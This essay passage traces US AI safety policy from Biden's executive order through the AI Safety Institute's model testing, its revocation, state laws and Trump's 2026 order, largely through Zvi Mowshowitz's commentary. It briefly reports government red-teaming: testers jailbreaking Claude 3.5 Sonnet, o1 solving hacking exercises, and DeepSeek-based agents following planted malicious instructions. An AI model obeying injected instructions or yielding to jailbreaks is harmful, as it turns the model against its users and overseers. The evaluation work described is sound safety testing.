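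Mowshowitz called the appointment an excellent choice. He doubted that there was a crisis and thought the article was more likely an attempt to start one, as part of what he described as a deliberate smear campaign. He wrote that if scientists really were angry that NIST had bypassed its normal hiring procedures, then good riddance, because those procedures made it nearly impossible to hire anyone competent and the order had deliberately provided ways around them.

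Mowshowitz had reason to distrust a story that relied on so few unnamed people, but he offered no evidence of a campaign. He also quoted a more serious critic, Eli Dourado, who said that NIST had a reputation as a non-ideological agency and that the appointment undermined it, "for better or for worse". Mowshowitz answered that making such claims causes the damage they describe. He saw nothing ideological in caring about existential risk at an office whose job included preventing it.

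That reply is only partly convincing. The order assigned work on weapons of mass destruction and on models that evade human control, and few people had more experience than Christiano in testing for such things. But Dourado was talking about how NIST would look to people who don't share the office's premise, and there were such people. Many technical readers got the news from Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which put Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI development ends in "doom" near the top. Commerce confirmed Christiano as head of AI safety in April 2024.

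### Testing the models

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but no power to block a release.

That October, Biden made this testing role official in a national security memorandum the order had required. He named the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two advanced models within 180 days. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks.

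Mowshowitz went through the memorandum clause by clause in *AI #88* (2024) and, apart from a few points, judged it "a nothingburger". His main objection was that everything was voluntary: "What do they plan to do when Meta says no?" He thought the instructions for the institute's written guidance were too narrow on catastrophic risks. He found the target of testing two models odd, since the point was to test whichever models needed it. He was pleased to find self-improvement on the list of dangers, and delighted that attracting foreign AI experts was now a national security priority.

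Two of his complaints were weaker. He blamed "stupid jurisdictional reasons" for leaving nuclear risks with the Energy Department, but its laboratories hold the classified knowledge a tester would need. He also wrote that the memorandum overlooked the theft of model weights, but he quoted its warning that foreign actors may try to obtain technical artifacts that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use. Weights are the obvious example of such artifacts.

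The institute published its first results in November 2024, after it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers succeeded in most cases, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) that were already public.

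In December the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. The US institute gave it 40 public hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45 percent of them, against 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. It also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models had.

These tests gave the government firsthand evidence about models that it would otherwise have known about mainly through their developers. But the public saw each set of results only after the model was on sale, and the institute depended on companies that could withdraw their cooperation.

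### Threatened cuts and a new name

Kelly left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly people recently hired or promoted, expected to lose their jobs within days. According to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, sources told Axios to expect 497 cuts. NIST had about 3,400 employees. Nearly everyone at the institute was new enough to be at risk.

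Mowshowitz urged his readers to do whatever they could to stop the firings. He said he could understand an administration that refused to give up any AI capability for safety, though he did not agree. But he argued that the institute helped with both capability and safety, because it gave the government expertise and a way to test models against classified information. Destroying it would therefore hurt the administration's own interests. He did not think the administration was targeting AI safety in particular, and attributed the firings to a general hostility to government employees.

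A former senior Commerce official told Axios that the government would know less about what the world's most powerful models could do (*How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025). Lawfare found the threat to the institute less surprising than the other cuts at NIST, because Biden's team had built the institute around reducing risk and Vice President JD Vance had just made clear in Paris that the new administration would not continue that agenda.

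The mass firing did not extend to the institute. Dean Ball, a policy writer, explained in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the administration had revised its memo on probationary staff to say it was not ordering agencies to dismiss them. Ball thought the federal government should keep a strong ability to test whether advanced models could help malicious people cause catastrophes.

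In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center still kept much of the old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also became responsible for assessing foreign models. That September it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

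Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a leading role in testing models for national security risks. Mowshowitz approved of the plan as a whole in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025). His main objection to most of its provisions was that they were too weak to achieve their goals. He had made a similar criticism of Biden's memorandum.

By June 2026 the center had agreements with five developers to test models before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026). Trump's order that month largely extended this practice to more federal agencies. He had dropped a draft in May over fears that a 90-day review would hurt American companies competing with China, and the version he signed cut the period to 30 days, according to CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (2026). The reviews remained voluntary.

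## Republican repeal pledges and the revocation

In the days after Biden signed the order, the journalist Matthew Yglesias suggested that the press should give the administration's AI safety work little coverage. He wrote that if it "becomes a high-profile topic it will induce Republicans to oppose it." Mowshowitz reprinted the remark without comment.

Trump soon promised to cancel the order. In mid-November 2024 The Washington Times reported that he had been pledging this for "nearly a year", which puts the first pledges around the end of 2023. On 8 July 2024, the Republican National Committee adopted a platform with the same promise, as Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) reported that week. TIME incorrectly gives the date as 8 June.

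Yglesias was right that Republicans would oppose the order, but publicity doesn't explain their opposition well. That July, Fortune noted that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, and Trump mentioned it only once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need. In a June poll, 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for caution, so the exact figures deserve some doubt. Still, the opposition seems to have come more from Trump and his allies than from Republican voters.

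### The Republican case

The platform called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order forced officials to create complex new burdens for small businesses and risked giving up America's lead to China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also feared that the United States would "hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead. JD Vance, then a senator and Trump's running mate, worried that premature regulation would protect big technology companies from new competitors.

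The Commerce Department expected the reporting requirement to cover no more than 15 companies, so it was unlikely to affect small businesses. The argument about innovation was therefore mostly a prediction about later rules.

The complaint about political bias concerned other parts of the order. *Trump's AI vision*, a column in The Blaze, objected to the order's sections on equity and climate change and to "hypothetical existential risks", which Mowshowitz had been sorry to see left out of the opening section. Elon Musk, who advised Trump, had warned of "woke AI" with liberal biases. The order contained a good deal about discrimination, but it did not tell companies what political views their chatbots could express. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with the complaint, and wrote in 2026 that the order had "contained some woke nonsense".

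Opponents also thought Biden had misused his powers by relying on the Defense Production Act in peacetime. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, said Biden had claimed "so much unilateral authority" that he politicized AI and derailed bipartisan work on legislation. Thierer had a point, because the next president could not have revoked a law alone, but waiting for Congress might have produced nothing. In July 2024, TIME counted more than 80 AI bills in Congress and thought none was likely to pass soon.

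The order's defenders thought a great deal would be lost if it were repealed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told TIME that repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, summed up Trump's message on AI as "You're on your own", because repeal would end provisions meant to protect people from biased automated decisions.

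### What Mowshowitz expected

In a February 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with a podcast, Mowshowitz said that Trump, if elected, would presumably revoke the order and take little interest in its concerns. He was bothered that Trump had promised to repeal it outright instead of modifying it. Most of it, he said, was "transparently good government stuff" to which nobody had raised a reasonable objection, as far as he could tell. This was too dismissive, because three months earlier he had published a long collection of objections and called the slippery-slope argument usually valid.

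Mowshowitz said the duty to report very large training runs and data centers was "by far" more important than everything else in the order. He joked that Meta could comply by writing that it was training a giant model and would give it to everyone to see what happened, but the government would then know about the model and could react. The duty also established that training a plausibly dangerous system was the government's business, which implied a right to intervene later. After that, he most valued the effort to hire people who understood AI. He thought only Congress could do anything more substantial.

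He also thought Trump might help. He called Trump "a viber" who could change his mind once AI began to affect people and they complained. A Republican president might then have a better chance than Biden of getting regulation through Congress, much as Richard Nixon, a committed anticommunist, had been able to open relations with China.

By July 2024 Mowshowitz was telling readers to plan for repeal. In *AI #72* he wrote of the order, "We can't rely on it," and he did not expect federal law to adopt similar principles. He thought Trump opposed the order because it was Biden's and because Trump disliked regulation in general. He considered lobbying by Andreessen's firm, a16z, a possible additional cause, but not a necessary one.

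Lobbying probably mattered more than that. According to Fortune, Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz said the two of them had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Trump said in June that California's "tech guys" had given him $12 million. But he had made his pledge months before he mentioned the money, so the donations better explain why he kept it than why he made it.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard instead blamed the growing partisanship on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense", because Republicans in California were voting for the bill and Trump had promised repeal long before it could have influenced him, which the dates confirm.

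Mowshowitz thought the pledge to repeal the order strengthened the case for SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In his view, the best argument against a California law was that the federal government could do the job better, through Congress or the existing agencies. That argument failed if Trump was going to stop the agencies from doing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so California had no such law when Trump took office.

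### The revocation

Biden took two more large steps on AI in his last weeks in office, with an order to build data centers for advanced models on federal land and a rule limiting exports of AI chips. In *AI #99* (January 2025), Mowshowitz pointed out that Trump could undo either, and described the chip rule as "Biden proposing something to Trump." Both measures extended parts of the earlier program. Companies using the federal sites would have had to help the AI Safety Institute evaluate their models, and the chip rule used 10^26 operations to define the training of a frontier model.

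Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. He left the data center order in place, and Frazier (2025) suggested in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that he may have done so because he wanted the industry to grow. Trump revoked that order too in July. The Commerce Department had announced in May that it would not enforce the chip rule.

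Mowshowitz gave the revocation one paragraph in *AI #100* (2025). He wrote that revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it, and that the compute threshold mattered most. But he had seen several claims that the reporting requirement was the part that would not survive, because the government had "somehow" not finished implementing it. If so, he wrote, the country would need state action even more, and he would consider the case for leaving AI to the federal government "definitively tested and found incorrect."

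He was right about the law. Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instruction, but a regulation or guideline that an agency has issued stays in force until the agency changes it. To repeal a final regulation, the agency must usually announce the change and take public comments. It can withdraw guidance much more easily, and a proposed rule isn't binding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explained that the AI Safety Institute's staff could also keep working unless Trump told Commerce otherwise.

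This protected less than it might seem to. Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies within days. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, it directed departments to review the work done under Biden's order. Officials were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Biden's work therefore survived where the new administration found it useful. In April, for example, the White House budget office replaced his rules for agencies' own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers and still required safeguards for high-impact uses.

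The claims about the reporting requirement were also correct. Commerce had only proposed its permanent rule, so no final rule was in place to outlast the revocation. The new administration could have finished the rule under the Defense Production Act, which was still law, but it did not.

Whether this was the most important loss depends on what one wanted from the order. The reporting provisions were its main direct demand on AI companies, and Mowshowitz also saw them as groundwork for later controls. But the government learned more about what models could do from the institute's voluntary tests, which needed neither the threshold nor the order. Most leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments. TIME had predicted that repeal might therefore have no immediate effect on national security. With the order gone, however, the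 companies could stop sharing at any time.

Mowshowitz's conclusion about the federal government was too broad. The revocation showed that an executive order is a weak basis for AI policy, but Congress had not passed a federal AI law, so the revocation could not show what would happen under one.

### The threshold moves to the states

The states did act. Mowshowitz had noted in *AI #99* that California's SB 53 was then only an "intent bill", a statement of what its sponsor hoped to write. Newsom signed the finished bill in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

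New York's legislature also used 10^26 in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

California's law is in some ways stricter than Biden's order, since a company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan. But it does not require a company to tell the government when it starts a large training run. The states kept the order's computing threshold without this reporting requirement, which Mowshowitz had wanted.

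Republicans in Washington had tried to stop the states before either governor signed. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have paused most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the provision would have nearly eliminated state rules aimed at AI and replaced them with "nothing." In July, Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states". That month, Mowshowitz called the prospect of an attack on all state AI regulation "rather worrisome".

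In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, which supports the order. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) objected that the order contained no specific AI policy beyond removing barriers and encouraging adoption. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, since that takes Congress or a court. The administration also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described in May 2026.

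### Trump's own order

By then the White House was considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea Trump's officials had mocked under Biden. The change followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned him that even voluntary vetting would work like a licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Opponents of Biden's order had made the same argument in 2023.

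Trump hesitated, then signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing also covers "preclearance, or permitting". A classified test of models' hacking ability determines which ones the order covers. Policy writer Dean Ball bet that officials were keeping the test secret to hide that they could not agree on a better threshold than 10^26.

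Mowshowitz did not believe the disclaimer. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026), he called the system a "de facto mandatory" licensing regime, because no leading developer could safely refuse the president. This resembled the argument he had resisted in 2023, that a mild rule was the start of a harsh one. He had better evidence for it this time, since the government had already blocked some companies from early access to Mythos. He also complained that the order dealt only with cyberattacks and did nothing about the theft of model weights. Biden's order had gone further on both points.

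Mowshowitz still preferred Trump's order to nothing, and wanted Congress to turn it into law as soon as possible. That is hard to reconcile with his January 2025 verdict that the case for federal action had failed. His prediction that Trump would change his mind once AI became alarming enough was more accurate, though Trump acted by executive order and not through Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released only a draft federal framework by then, according to CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*.

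Mowshowitz wrote with regret that the United States had once had the chance to regulate advanced AI in ways that were hard to abuse, through "the frontier parts of the Biden EO" and SB 1047. At that time, he wrote, people carefully debated clauses to guard against government abuse, but "that window is closed now." His account fits SB 1047 better than Biden's order, which White House staff drafted and which let the Commerce Secretary rewrite the thresholds. The order was hard to abuse mainly because it asked so little of companies.
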